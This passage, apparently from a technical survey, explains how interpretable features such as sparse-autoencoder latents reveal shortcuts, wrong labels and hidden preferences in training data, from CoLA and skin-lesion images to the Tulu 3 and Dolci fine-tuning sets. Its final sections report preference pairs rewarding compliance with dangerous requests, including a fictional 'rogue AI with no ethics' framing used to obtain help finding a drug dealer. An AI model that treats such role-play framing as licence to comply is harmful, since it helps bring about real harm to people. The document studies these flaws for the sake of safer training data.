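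Bolaños and colleagues' audio method comes closest to naming the cue automatically. It masks short segments of a recording to see which ones affect the classifier's output, and silences everything except the most important tenth. Six audio-language models then describe what remains. For each class, another language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings and proposes up to five concepts that recur in that class and are absent from the others. The method keeps a concept only if at least three of the six models support it.

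To test this, the researchers built datasets with known shortcuts from recordings in which two sounds naturally occur together. In one dataset, every recording of applause also contained laughter. The classifier trained on it had an average recall (the mean of the recall for applause and the recall for all other sounds) of 0.943 on similar recordings and 0.868 on applause without laughter. The method returned "laughter" as a concept with the support of five of the six models, ahead of "applause" with four. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, it returned no such concept.

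Four of the five classifiers trained on paired sounds did significantly worse without the accompanying sound, and the method clearly identified three of these four shortcuts. For birds recorded in wind, it returned only "continuous sound", so an auditor would have to listen to the recordings to understand the label. The classifier for the fifth pair, dogs and clocks, had not learned to use the clock, so this pair served as a control, and the method did not return clocks for it. These results are encouraging, but five pairs are limited evidence.

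For the applause classifier without laughter, the method also returned two unexpected concepts, "explosion" and "beep". "Explosion" was a captioning error. Half of the 30 recordings contained music, and a fragment of music can sound like a beep when everything around it is silent. An auditor who read only the list of concepts would have suspected an electronic signal in the recordings, so listening to a few examples is as necessary for audio as reading them is for text.

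*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) builds on the three-model comparison of Achara and colleagues, which produced one map for the whole dataset. The new method produces two maps of where the evidence lies in each image: one for the evidence that the suspect classifier shares with the attribute classifier, and one for the evidence that it shares with the classifier trained on balanced data. It then groups images with similar maps.

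One of the five test datasets consisted of celebrity portraits, and the task was to recognise blond hair. For training, the researchers chose 4,500 blond women and 4,500 men with other hair colours, but only 500 blond men and 500 women with other hair colours. In the resulting maps, the evidence for the task was concentrated around the hair, while the evidence related to gender was lower down, around the clothing and background. The groups of images also had different error rates. In one group, the classifier was wrong on nine of the ten most typical images, most of which showed blond men.

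Across the five datasets, the fifth of the images with the highest estimated risk contained well over a fifth of the errors, so an auditor with limited time could start with those images. But the method requires a recorded attribute for every training image. It can show where a suspected shortcut appears and whom it affects, but it can't find shortcuts that nobody suspects.

### False alarms from testing many features

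A search over a whole SAE will always return some latents that appear to predict the label. The SAE that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 latents. If none of them were related to the label and the auditor tested each at p < 0.001, about 66 would still pass by chance (65,536 × 0.001). Each would come with a description, and a person looking for shortcuts could think of a convincing explanation for why many of them predict the label.

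The Bonferroni correction, described earlier for word counts, applies here too. For a 5% risk of any false alarm, the p-value limit is 0.05/65,536, or about 7.6 in ten million, which corresponds to a z of about 4.9. The difference needed to reach this z depends on the size of the dataset. For a latent that is active in about 10% of texts, the standard error of the difference between two classes of n texts each is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9/n).

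| Texts per class | Standard error | Smallest difference that passes | AUC at that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.9 points | 9.4 points | 0.547 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 3.0 points | 0.515 |
| 50,000 | 0.19 points | 0.9 points | 0.505 |

With 500 texts per class, the corrected significance test misses moderate shortcuts, especially ones that the SAE has split among several latents, while with 50,000 it flags differences too small to affect any classifier. The test is therefore useful for discarding chance findings, but the auditor should rank the remaining findings by the size of the difference.

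The auditor can make the test less strict in two ways without admitting more false alarms. One is to first drop every latent that is active in very few texts, as long as the auditor does this without looking at the labels. The auditor can also split the data in half, pick the 100 most promising latents in one half, and test only those in the other. This raises the significance threshold from 7.6 in ten million to 5 in ten thousand, but leaves half as many texts for each step.

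An auditor who can accept a few false alarms can instead limit the share of findings that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position i at which the p-value is at most (i/m) × q. It accepts every finding up to that position, and on average no more than a fraction q of them are false. With 65,536 latents and q at 10%, an auditor could accept 400 findings if the 400th p-value were no higher than about 0.0006. This guarantee holds when the tests are independent or dependent in certain ways, whereas Bonferroni's holds under any kind of dependence. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends this general approach of pairing a very large set of readable features with tests designed for many hypotheses.

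None of these corrections protects against a real correlation with a wrong explanation. The latent that separated news items by length would have passed any of them, even though its description was about programming notation.

### Task features that look irrelevant

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and reject a feature that belongs to the task. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the label marks texts about causality, and the best latent, with an AUC of 0.947, activates on questions that begin with "Why". The researchers list this latent as potentially spurious, but it could equally be a sensible feature, because asking why something happened is asking about its cause. Which it is depends on whether the labelling rule concerns the subject of a text or the wording of a question.

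In their fake-news dataset, the best latent responds to conspiracy theories and secretive organisations, with an AUC of 0.968. The researchers call it clever, but it may also be a shortcut, because a classifier that used nothing else would flag an accurate news report about a conspiracy theory. Two careful people could disagree about how to classify these two latents, so an audit should record each judgement and the reason for it.

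Using a language model to choose the latents does not remove the problem. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the researchers had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. It ranked the living-room latent first and one for laboratory equipment last. On the French translations, the laboratory latent had the highest AUC, 0.648, slightly above the living-room latent's 0.640. With 300 test sentences, a gap that small could easily be chance, and the researchers suggest that either the description is poor or the translated test set has a shortcut of its own. Either way, nobody could have predicted from the description that the laboratory latent would do as well as the obvious one. Keeping only the latents that the model ranked as most relevant improved results on new data for two of three tasks, but not for the third, recognising politicians among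 historical figures. The researchers concluded that the probe for that task needed all eight latents, including those whose descriptions seemed to have little to do with politics.

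## Finding wrong labels with interpretable features

To find wrong labels, an auditor picks a feature that means the same thing as the label and rereads the examples where the two disagree. For example, if a dataset marks toxic comments and an SAE has a latent for insults, a comment labelled "harmless" that strongly activates this latent is worth rereading.

The auditor searches the feature descriptions for one that matches the labelling rule, then reads some of the activating examples in case the description is wrong. The examples where the feature and the label disagree fall into two lists, those where the feature is active but the label is absent, and those where the label is present but the feature is inactive. One list is usually much more useful than the other. Suppose half of 1,000 comments are truly toxic, annotators mislabelled 10% of each half, and the feature is active on 60% of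 the toxic comments and 6% of the harmless ones.

| Disagreement | Comments | Wrong labels among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "harmless", latent active | 57 | 30 | 53% |
| Labelled "toxic", latent inactive | 227 | 47 | 21% |

Only 10% of the labels in a random sample would be wrong, so both lists save the auditor time. The first is better because this latent seldom activates on a harmless comment but misses 40% of the toxic ones. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

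odds that the label is wrong = odds before looking × P(latent value | label wrong) / P(latent value | label right)

Before the auditor checks the latent, the odds that a label is wrong are 1 to 9. For a comment labelled "harmless", an active latent multiplies these odds by 0.60/0.06, or 10. For one labelled "toxic", an inactive latent multiplies them by only 0.94/0.40, or 2.35. The auditor can also sort the suspect "harmless" comments by activation strength, but not the suspect "toxic" ones, because their activations are all zero.

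The calculation assumes that the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the latent's gaps. If the annotators marked sarcastic insults as harmless and the latent is also inactive on them, those wrong labels appear in neither list.

### Why a fixed feature could help

A dense probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights, and Kantamneni and colleagues trained theirs on at most 1,024 examples. With more weights than examples, a logistic regression can generally reproduce any set of labels, right or wrong, unless a penalty keeps the weights small. Scattered labelling errors have little influence on a single-latent threshold, because it can divide 1,024 examples into two classes in at most 2,048 ways, counting both directions. Even a free choice among a million latents allows only about two billion of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible labellings.

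Wrong labels are harder to find when the mistakes are consistent. Confident learning missed most of the wrong labels in RVL-CDIP because the classifiers had learned the archive's mistakes along with its rules. An SAE trains without the labels, so the annotators' habits cannot change what a latent responds to, though they can still influence which latent the auditor picks. In ImageNet's "tiger cat" class, a latent for tigers would predict the label quite well, but it would match the wrong labels. The auditor should choose the feature by its meaning and use its AUC only as a check.

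### Concepts without a feature of their own

The method fails when no single feature represents the concept. In one dataset that Kantamneni and colleagues used, the labels mark questions about what people believe. A dense probe reached an AUC of 0.985, so the activations contained the information, but the best single latent reached only 0.638. An auditor who reviewed every example where that latent and the label differ would mostly find that the label was correct.

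Some concepts match a latent almost perfectly but can be detected without one. For instance, a text search could replace the "living room" latent. The search would obviously need a French version for French sentences, but an auditor might not expect the latent to be inactive on French. That inactivity would fill the second list with correctly labelled French examples.

This leaves concepts that have their own latent but that no simple rule can detect. Grammar looks like a good candidate, although a sentence can be ungrammatical in many different ways.

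### Disputed sentences in CoLA

CoLA is a dataset of sentences from the linguistics literature, each labeled as acceptable English or not. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent, out of about a million, that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. On its own, it predicted the CoLA labels with an AUC of 0.76. They read sentences that activated the latent but were labeled grammatical, and many seemed ungrammatical.

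They later made the same discovery with an ordinary logistic regression on the dense activations. They trained it on the CoLA labels and listed the sentences labelled "grammatical" that it most confidently classified as ungrammatical. The table shows four sentences from the two lists, with an assessment of each by the standards of written English.

| Sentence labelled "grammatical" | Found by | Assessment |
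|---|---|---|
| "He will can go" | Latent | Ungrammatical |
| "An example of these substances be tobacco." | Both | Ungrammatical |
| "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did." | Latent | Grammatical |
| "Susan hopes herself to sleep." | Regression | Ungrammatical |

The Gilgamesh sentence is unusual but grammatical. English speakers can move a verb phrase to the front for emphasis, as in "she promised to win, and win she did". Another of the latent's top five sentences does the same, so the latent may respond partly to unusual word order. Most readers would find all five of the regression's sentences ungrammatical, so its list may be cleaner, but five sentences are too few to be sure.

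The latent also misses many errors, so we can conclude little from its being inactive on a sentence. An earlier post by the same team lists "The bear sniff" and "Brown equipped a camera at Jones." among the sentences labelled "ungrammatical" on which the latent was inactive. The team thought some labels in this list were wrong too, but the labels on these two sentences look right.

### How many CoLA labels are wrong

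Kantamneni and colleagues estimated how many CoLA labels are wrong by asking three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) to judge 1,000 random sentences. Taking the majority verdict as correct, they found that 25% of the original labels were wrong. In a similar check by CoLA's builders, the combined verdict of five linguistics PhD students differed from the labels on 13% of sentences.

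Both figures can be accurate measures of disagreement, but they cannot both be the share of wrong labels. If the linguists differ from the labels on 13% of sentences and the models differ from the labels on 25%, the models and the linguists must differ from each other on at least 12%, assuming the two samples are comparable. The linguists or the models are therefore wrong about many sentences, and it may well be the models. For instance, the models rejected the Gilgamesh sentence and every sentence in the two published lists.

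The instructions to the models may also have inflated the 25%. The prompt in the earlier post required correct punctuation as well as correct grammar, and gave a full stop at the end of a statement as an example. The team had first asked only about acceptability, and considered it a basic mistake when the models accepted sentences without full stops. But a missing full stop does not make a sentence ungrammatical, so the stricter prompt tests a different rule from the one used for CoLA's labels.

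The 2025 paper describes the same three models and the same number of sentences but does not include its prompt, which may be the one from the post. If so, the effect could be considerable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 of the 1,000 sentences are labeled "grammatical" and one in ten of these lacks a full stop. Models that followed the prompt would reject all 70. Those sentences would account for up to 7 of the 25 percentage points, even if none contained a grammatical error.

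Punctuation may also have improved the latent's results. As the paper prints them, two of its top five sentences have no final full stop, and a third is a statement that ends in a question mark. All five of the regression's sentences have suitable final punctuation. The classifiers read the activations at the last token, which is usually the punctuation mark. If the latent responds partly to odd endings and the judges' instructions penalised them, the latent and the judges would agree for a reason unrelated to grammar. An auditor could test this by correcting the final punctuation of every sentence and rerunning both the latent and the judges.

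CoLA probably contains a fair number of wrong or disputable labels, since the linguists' check found this too, but the 25% figure is a poor estimate of how many.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

The team compared three classifiers trained on the original labels: the single latent, a probe on 128 latents and the dense logistic regression. All three matched the models' judgments on roughly 75% of held-out sentences, about as often as the original labels did. But on the sentences whose original labels the models had marked as wrong, the single latent was the most accurate, the 128-latent probe came second and the regression was well behind.

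If the latent did better on these sentences and no better overall, it must have done worse on the others. Let m be the share of wrong labels, a the overall accuracy and a_w the accuracy on the mislabelled sentences. The accuracy on the rest is then

a_r = (a − m × a_w) / (1 − m)

The table applies this to 1,000 sentences with 250 wrong labels. The 30% and 50% accuracies on the mislabelled sentences are illustrative, not results from the paper.

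| | Copy of the original labels | Classifier close to the labels | Classifier further from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 250 mislabelled sentences | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Accuracy on the other 750 | 100% | 90% | 83% |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Disagreements with the labels | 0 | 150 | 250 |
| Wrong labels among them | 0 | 75 | 125 |

With only two classes, a classifier is right about a mislabelled sentence exactly when it disagrees with the label. Its accuracy on these sentences is therefore the share of wrong labels an auditor would find by rereading every disagreement. In both illustrative classifiers, half of the disagreements are false alarms, because any classifier exactly as accurate as the original labels must raise one false alarm for every wrong label it finds.

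On these figures, the single latent would give the auditor a longer list than the regression, containing more of the wrong labels but no higher a proportion of them. That could still be useful, because only 25% of sentences reread at random would have wrong labels. But the auditor could also lengthen the regression's list by lowering the probability at which it counts a sentence as ungrammatical. A fairer comparison would take the same number of top-ranked disagreements from each classifier and count the wrong labels among them.

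A high score on the mislabelled sentences also means little by itself, because a coin toss would get 50% of them right by ignoring the labels. The latent's overall accuracy is better evidence that it partly tracks whether a sentence is grammatical, insofar as the models' judgments are reliable.

A feature's readable description matters less for finding wrong labels than for finding shortcuts. An auditor can learn something unexpected about the data from "fires on a final full stop", but "fires on ungrammatical text" repeats what the labels in a grammar dataset are supposed to record. A classifier trained on those labels already picks out ungrammatical sentences.

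### Training on deliberately flipped labels

CoLA is a single dataset with no agreed set of correct labels. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately flipping some labels, training on the altered labels and testing on untouched ones. If probes on SAE latents are more robust to wrong labels, they should lose less accuracy than dense probes as more labels are flipped.

Preliminary results in Kantamneni and colleagues' 2024 post seemed to confirm this. With 30% of labels flipped, the SAE probe beat logistic regression on at least 40% of about 60 datasets, and at higher rates it won on more than 60%, by larger margins. The team explained that a probe with only a small set of meaningful features has few ways to fit wrong labels. The advantage was strongest on tasks that ask whether a text contains a certain phrase, where a single latent is often enough.

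The 2025 paper extended the experiment to 113 datasets and found no meaningful average advantage for the SAE probe at any of eleven label-flipping rates from 0 to 50%. The SAE probe still performed better on some individual datasets, but it performed worse as the noise increased. Repeating the experiment with another reader model, Llama-3.1-8B, also showed no advantage.

| | 2024 post | 2025 paper |
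|---|---|---|
| Datasets | About 60 | 113 |
| Latents in the SAE | About 1 million | About 16,000 |
| Latents in the probe | 100 | 128 |
| Penalty on the SAE probe's weights | L2 | L1 |
| Compared with | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| Main summary | Share of datasets won | Average difference in AUC |

Several things changed at once, so it is unclear which of them removed the advantage. The team has said that its early successes with SAEs tended to disappear once it compared them with stronger methods. That explains other parts of the study better than this one, because both versions of the label-noise experiment compared SAEs with logistic regression.

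The choice of SAE may have contributed. For the post, the team tried several SAEs and kept the one that most often beat the other methods on test data, which favours an SAE that happened to do well on those datasets. The paper warns against selecting SAEs this way. In the paper, the number of latents in the SAE made little difference to the quality of probes on unflipped labels, so the SAE's smaller size is a less likely explanation.

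The two summaries also measure different things. In the post, the method wins on 40% of datasets at 30% noise, which doesn't show an average improvement because it could lose on the other 60%. The post's results at higher noise rates are harder to reconcile with the paper.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect less from the SAE probe than from a single fixed latent. The flipped labels decide which 128 latents enter the probe and what weight each one gets. Suppose the classes are balanced, a latent has a mean of μ₁ in one class and μ₀ in the other, and a share η of the labels is flipped at random. The expected difference in means between the two labelled groups is

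[(1 − η)μ₁ + ημ₀] − [ημ₁ + (1 − η)μ₀] = (1 − 2η)(μ₁ − μ₀)

At 40% noise, the difference shrinks to a fifth of its original size, while the random variation in the means stays about the same. Finding the right latents with 1,024 examples is roughly as hard as with 41 correctly labelled ones (1,024 × 0.2²). At 50% noise, the difference is zero and the labels contain no information, so no method can do better than chance.

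An auditor who chooses one latent by its meaning avoids this problem, because the labels play no part in the choice. The experiments with flipped labels are therefore evidence that SAE probes don't generally protect against label noise, but they don't test reviewing the examples where a label disagrees with a single feature. They also cover only random errors, and a fixed feature is most useful when the errors are consistent.

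### Wrong annotations in a bank of visual concepts

For images, an auditor can create a feature directly from the label's name. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hide and Seek* while developing a method for measuring which visual concepts a model relies on. They used a version of Broden, an image collection that has, for each concept, one set of images that supposedly show it and another set that don't. When their first results were inconsistent, they checked the data.

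The check used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. For each of 170 concepts, the researchers turned the concept's name into a vector and measured how far each image's vector pointed in that direction. If SigLIP represents the concept well and the annotations are right, this measurement should separate the two sets of images.

The features separated some concepts poorly. When the researchers looked at the images for the worst of these, they found that the annotations were wrong, although they had expected SigLIP to be at fault. They dropped 27 of the 170 concepts, including "beak", "clock", "faucet" and "bedroom". The mistakes were probably visible because each feature came from the concept's name alone, so no annotation had influenced it.

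Checking each concept as a whole detects only severe label corruption. If a share ε of the images labeled positive is mislabeled, the AUC of a perfect feature falls from 1 to 1 − ε/2. The AUC is a noticeably low 0.75 when half of the positive labels are wrong, but when 5% are wrong it is 0.975, which nobody would investigate. To find scattered errors, an auditor has to rank the images within each concept and inspect the lowest-scoring positives first.

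Tokas and colleagues were cleaning data for another experiment and did not measure how well the check works. Since they inspected only the worst concepts, the remaining 143 may also contain wrong annotations. They also did not run confident learning or another black-box method on the same images, so it is unclear whether such a method would have found the same 27 concepts.

### Skin lesions with the same description

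Named features are appealing in medicine because doctors can check them. The detector that Chaudhry and colleagues built for medical images does not use named features, so it cannot identify which visible property of an image conflicts with the diagnosis. It can still be effective. In one example, retraining a network on the corrected data reduced its test errors by 33.8%.

In *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026) compared diagnoses with named features in Derm7pt, a set of 1,011 magnified images of skin lesions. Each image has a diagnosis and values for seven criteria that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One criterion is a blue-whitish veil over the lesion. The researchers grouped images with identical values on all seven criteria and looked for groups that contained both melanomas and other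 lesions.

Of the 305 groups, 50 were mixed, and they held 306 images, or 30.3% of the dataset. A classifier that uses only the criteria must assign the same diagnosis to every image in a group, so its accuracy is highest when it chooses the group's more common diagnosis. That classifies 226 of the 306 images correctly. Adding the 705 images in the unmixed groups gives a maximum accuracy of 931/1,011, or 92.1%.

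The other 80 diagnoses are not necessarily wrong. Two lesions with different diagnoses can share all seven values because a diagnosis is wrong, because somebody recorded a criterion wrongly, or because the criteria do not capture what distinguishes the lesions. Nápoles and colleagues examine one pair with the same recorded values, including looped "hairpin" blood vessels. One lesion was diagnosed as melanoma and the other as seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The researchers thought the vessels in the melanoma image looked irregular rather than looped, and they could clearly see pigmentation that had been recorded as absent. If dermatologists agree, the melanoma was diagnosed correctly but its features were recorded wrongly.

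The criteria also differ from the features in the earlier cases in that they are evidence for the diagnosis and do not define it. A blue-whitish veil appears in 195 of the images, and 62% of those are melanomas. An auditor who treated the veil as equivalent to melanoma would question the other diagnoses, about 74 in all, most of which are probably correct. Combining all seven criteria gives stronger evidence but still does not settle the diagnosis.

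The balance of diagnoses within a group roughly indicates which explanation is likely. Nápoles and colleagues treat a minority below 20% as annotation noise and a more even split as a sign of real clinical uncertainty. The minority averaged 31% across the mixed groups, and nine groups were evenly split. But a minority can fall below 20% only in a group of at least six images, and the mixed groups average about six. In a group of four, a single mistaken diagnosis already produces a minority of 25%, so the rule would wrongly attribute many isolated errors to clinical uncertainty.

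Deleting the disputed images would make the labels and features agree, but it would also remove many melanomas. The mixed groups contain 136 of the 252 melanomas (54%), because the criteria are least decisive for these lesions, which are the most important to identify.

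## Auditing instruction and preference data before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers use it to turn a language model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. The data for this step has no class labels, so an auditor can't check which features predict the class.

In instruction data, each prompt comes with one response for the model to imitate. A shortcut here is a link between a property of the prompts and an unrelated property of the responses. If every response to a French prompt contained emojis, the model could learn to add emojis whenever somebody writes in French. In preference data, a person or another model chose between two responses to each prompt, and the label records that choice. Because the label is relative, the same response could be chosen in one pair and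 rejected in another.

A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one than it was before training. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen response, and y⁻ is the rejected one. π and π₀ are the probabilities assigned by the model during and before training, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls whenever the probability of the chosen response rises relative to that of the rejected one, whatever the reason. If chosen responses tend to be both more accurate and more heavily formatted, the model can lower its loss by learning either property or both.

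### Features that occur together

For data without labels, Jiang and colleagues look for pairs of SAE latents that occur together unexpectedly often. They record for every example whether each latent was active anywhere in it. If p_i and p_j are the shares of examples with latents i and j, and p_ij is the share with both, the pointwise mutual information and its normalised version are

PMI = log[p_ij / (p_i p_j)]

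NPMI = PMI / (−log p_ij)

NPMI is 1 if the two latents always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and approaches −1 as their rate of co-occurrence approaches zero. Suppose that, in 10,000 examples, one latent is active in 200 prompts, another in 150 responses, and both in 120 examples. By chance, both would be active in about three examples. The observed count is 40 times that, so the PMI is log 40, or 3.69. Dividing by −log 0.012, or 4.42, gives an NPMI of 0.83.

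Without the division, rare latents would dominate the list. Two latents that always occur together have a PMI of 0.69 if they appear in half of the examples and 9.2 if they appear in only one of 10,000, but their NPMI is 1 in both cases. Because a single chance co-occurrence can also give an NPMI of 1, the auditor should require a minimum number of joint occurrences.

Most of the remaining high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as a latent for dogs with one for pets. Jiang and colleagues remove these by comparing the embeddings of the two descriptions and keeping only pairs with a high NPMI and a low similarity (above 0.6 and below 0.2 on web comments and a sample of the Pile). Some such filter is necessary because 65,536 latents form more than two billion pairs. They also drop pairs that mostly activate on the same or neighbouring tokens, since these are usually one concept with two descriptions.

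Jiang and colleagues also filter out latents whose descriptions concern syntax, because they find them less interesting. Auditors should keep these latents, since without them the search could miss cues like the final full stop.

The method recovered links that the researchers had planted in only 1% of a collection, such as one between Croatian text and heavy emoji use. In the Pile, it linked latents for questions and answers to latents for software, and latents for biographies to latents for lists of categories. Both links are unsurprising because two large sources of the Pile are Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and Wikipedia. An auditor should expect many strong pairs to reflect only where the texts came from.

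### "I hope it is correct"

Tulu 3 is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Jiang and colleagues compared the latents in the prompts and responses of 10,000 examples from its instruction data. Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX were active in prompts whose responses activated latents for hope.

The examples showed the reason for this odd combination: many answers to math prompts contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The language model that wrote these answers had been instructed to include the sentence as part of the format. Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether the makers of Tulu 3 wanted their own model to learn the sentence. A language model that read the same examples in batches did not report the link.

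The researchers next looked for the kinds of prompts that were answered with the sentence. They compared parts of the dataset, identified five candidate properties, and checked that mathematical prompts answered with the sentence had them. They then wrote new prompts that varied these properties and gave them to the trained model.

Tulu 3 had learned to use the sentence, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the same base model, never used it. Tulu 3 was especially likely to use it when a question had several parts and a character in the story. Some coding questions of this form also triggered it, while coding questions with a single part and no character did so less often. The model had apparently tied the sentence partly to the form of the question, and that association carried over to coding.

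Counting common phrases in the responses would probably have found the sentence too. The latents were more useful for finding what the prompts had in common, which a phrase count on the responses can't show. The sentence itself does little harm, but a model could pick up a false statement or a habit of agreeing with the user in the same way.

### What annotators chose and what they could choose between

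*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea behind HypotheSAEs to preference pairs. The method first finds how the two responses in a pair differ, then which differences predict the choice. Suppose exactly one response contains an emoji in 300 of 1,000 pairs, and annotators chose that response in 195 of them. Responses with emojis then win 65% of the time. The other 700 pairs, where both responses or neither contain an emoji, give no direct evidence about whether people like emojis.

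The method computes an embedding of each response, subtracts one from the other, and trains an SAE on the differences. This SAE is tiny, with 32 latents, of which four are active in an average pair. A language model describes each latent after reading five pairs with large values. A second model then reads 300 other pairs and decides which response has more of the described property. If its verdicts do not correlate significantly with the latent, the method discards the description. Finally, a logistic regression estimates the effect of each latent z_j on the choice:

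P(A chosen) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ)

where ℓ is the difference in word count between responses A and B. Including length keeps the regression from crediting a feature with an advantage that longer responses have anyway.

An auditor can answer the first question before paying annotators, because it doesn't require labels. In two of the study's seven datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model was asked for four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in what they recommend. Annotators can express preferences only about the differences they see, so how a team generates responses limits what it can learn from the votes.

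The table shows some of the effects on a response's chance of being chosen. LMArena is a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and HH-RLHF is an early preference dataset from Anthropic.

| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
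| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps over advice on mindset | +17 points |

The first and third rows conflict. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal latent was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request, but most voters preferred the other response, which often contained unsafe content. These labels are correct if they are meant to record what voters like, but a developer who wants a safe model can't use them as they are. Mixing the two datasets would also give a model contradictory signals about refusals.

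Annotators probably rejected answers that mentioned sustainability because those answers were off topic. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. A political preference seems less likely, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the centre or on the left. A model trained on these pairs could still learn to avoid sustainability even when somebody asks about it.

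To test whether the refusal feature identified the harmful examples, the researchers reversed the labels of the LMArena pairs with the strongest values and trained reward models, which predict the response people would choose. A reward model trained on the original labels preferred the safe answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard benchmark, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained with 1,000 labels reversed preferred the safe answer on 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects. This is good evidence that the feature found the right pairs, although the researchers did not train a chatbot on them.

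The same analysis can show where a minority vote is not an error. In Community Alignment, responses in paragraphs lose to responses with bullet points by 48 points. But the effect varies widely between annotators, and the researchers estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs.

The 32 features leave much unexplained, predicting the choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with an objective answer, such as mathematics and coding, because text embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. Their method therefore can't detect annotators who choose a well-presented wrong answer. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) instead uses a language model to summarise the votes as a short list of written principles.

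### Finding preferences that hold only for some prompts

A preference for refusals is desirable when a user asks for something dangerous, but not when they ask for ordinary advice. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) search for preferences that depend on the prompt in this way, then check their predictions by training the model.

The researchers' main dataset was Dolci, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 models. Its preference data has about 260,000 pairs, labeled largely by heuristics and automated judges. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's instruction data, then used the resulting model both as the reader model and as the starting point for DPO. The features therefore represent concepts that this model already uses.

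A wide SAE splits concepts across multiple latents, so the researchers first clustered latents that tend to be active in the same texts. This produced 814 clusters from about 65,000 latents.

Next, they sort the preference pairs by subject. For every pair, they add up each cluster's activity across both responses, then group pairs with similar totals, which produces 512 groups. They ignore which response was chosen at this step. If they used those labels, one group might consist of pairs whose chosen response is a refusal, and finding that refusals win in that group would be circular.

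The third step measures how the chosen and rejected responses differ. A latent scores +1 for a pair if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. A cluster's score u for the pair is the average score of its latents.

The researchers then compare the mean of u inside a group with its mean in the rest of the data, using Welch's statistic:

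z = (ū_in − ū_out) / √(s²_in/n_in + s²_out/n_out)

where s² is the variance of u and n the number of pairs. For instance, suppose a refusal cluster has a mean score of 0.12 in a group of 400 pairs and 0.02 in the other 246,000, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. The difference is 0.10, its standard error is 0.015, and z is about 6.7. Comparing the group with the rest of the data, and not with zero, removes effects that occur everywhere, such as those of longer chosen responses.

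A final check repeats the comparison on each half of the data and keeps a finding only if the difference has the same sign in both. This is a weak filter on its own, because about half of the group-cluster combinations with no real effect would pass by chance, and there are up to 416,768 combinations in total. The ranking is more useful because it sorts findings by the smaller of the two differences, which favours effects that are large in both halves.

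A second version of the analysis starts from the prompts. It groups latents that are active on similar prompts, selects the pairs whose prompts activate each group most strongly, and tests whether the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs differ in an unusual way. This version can find narrow problems because a typical group of prompts makes up only about 0.1% of the data.

### What the R² of 0.9 measures

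Bhalla and colleagues tested these predictions by running DPO on Dolci. They gave prompts from Dolci to the model before and after DPO, passed both sets of responses through the SAE, and measured how much each cluster's activity had changed. They compared this change with the difference between chosen and rejected responses in the data. That difference accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9). For the version that starts from prompts, the R² was 0.58.

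The R² is a strong result, but it covers only the activity of latent clusters in one model, on prompts from the training dataset. Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes the result more broadly, as accurately predicting which behaviours training will amplify or suppress. A few large shifts, such as more formatting, can raise the R² even if the method predicts small changes badly. The same SAE supplies both the prediction and the measurement, so a change it can't represent doesn't count as an error. The team had to run separate tests to find out whether the model became less safe.

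Goodfire, the company behind the research, is building the method into Silico, a platform it markets to model developers, so it has a commercial interest in a favourable reading of these results.

### Refusals, invented links and flattery in Dolci

The most important finding was that Dolci contains pairs in which the chosen response complies with a dangerous request and the rejected one refuses. Many of these requests use a fictional setting as an excuse. In one prompt, the model must play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer.

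Bhalla and colleagues tested four models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, on standard safety benchmarks before and after DPO. As expected, the models complied with harmful requests more often after DPO. The largest model used the Tulu 3 preference data, so the problem was not specific to Dolci. The models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, which is an improvement, so a developer who measured only those refusals would have missed the problem.

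The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) accepted the finding in its own account of the work. It attributes part of the loss of safety to pairs of this kind, and notes that outsiders could trace the loss only because the data, training recipes and intermediate models are public.

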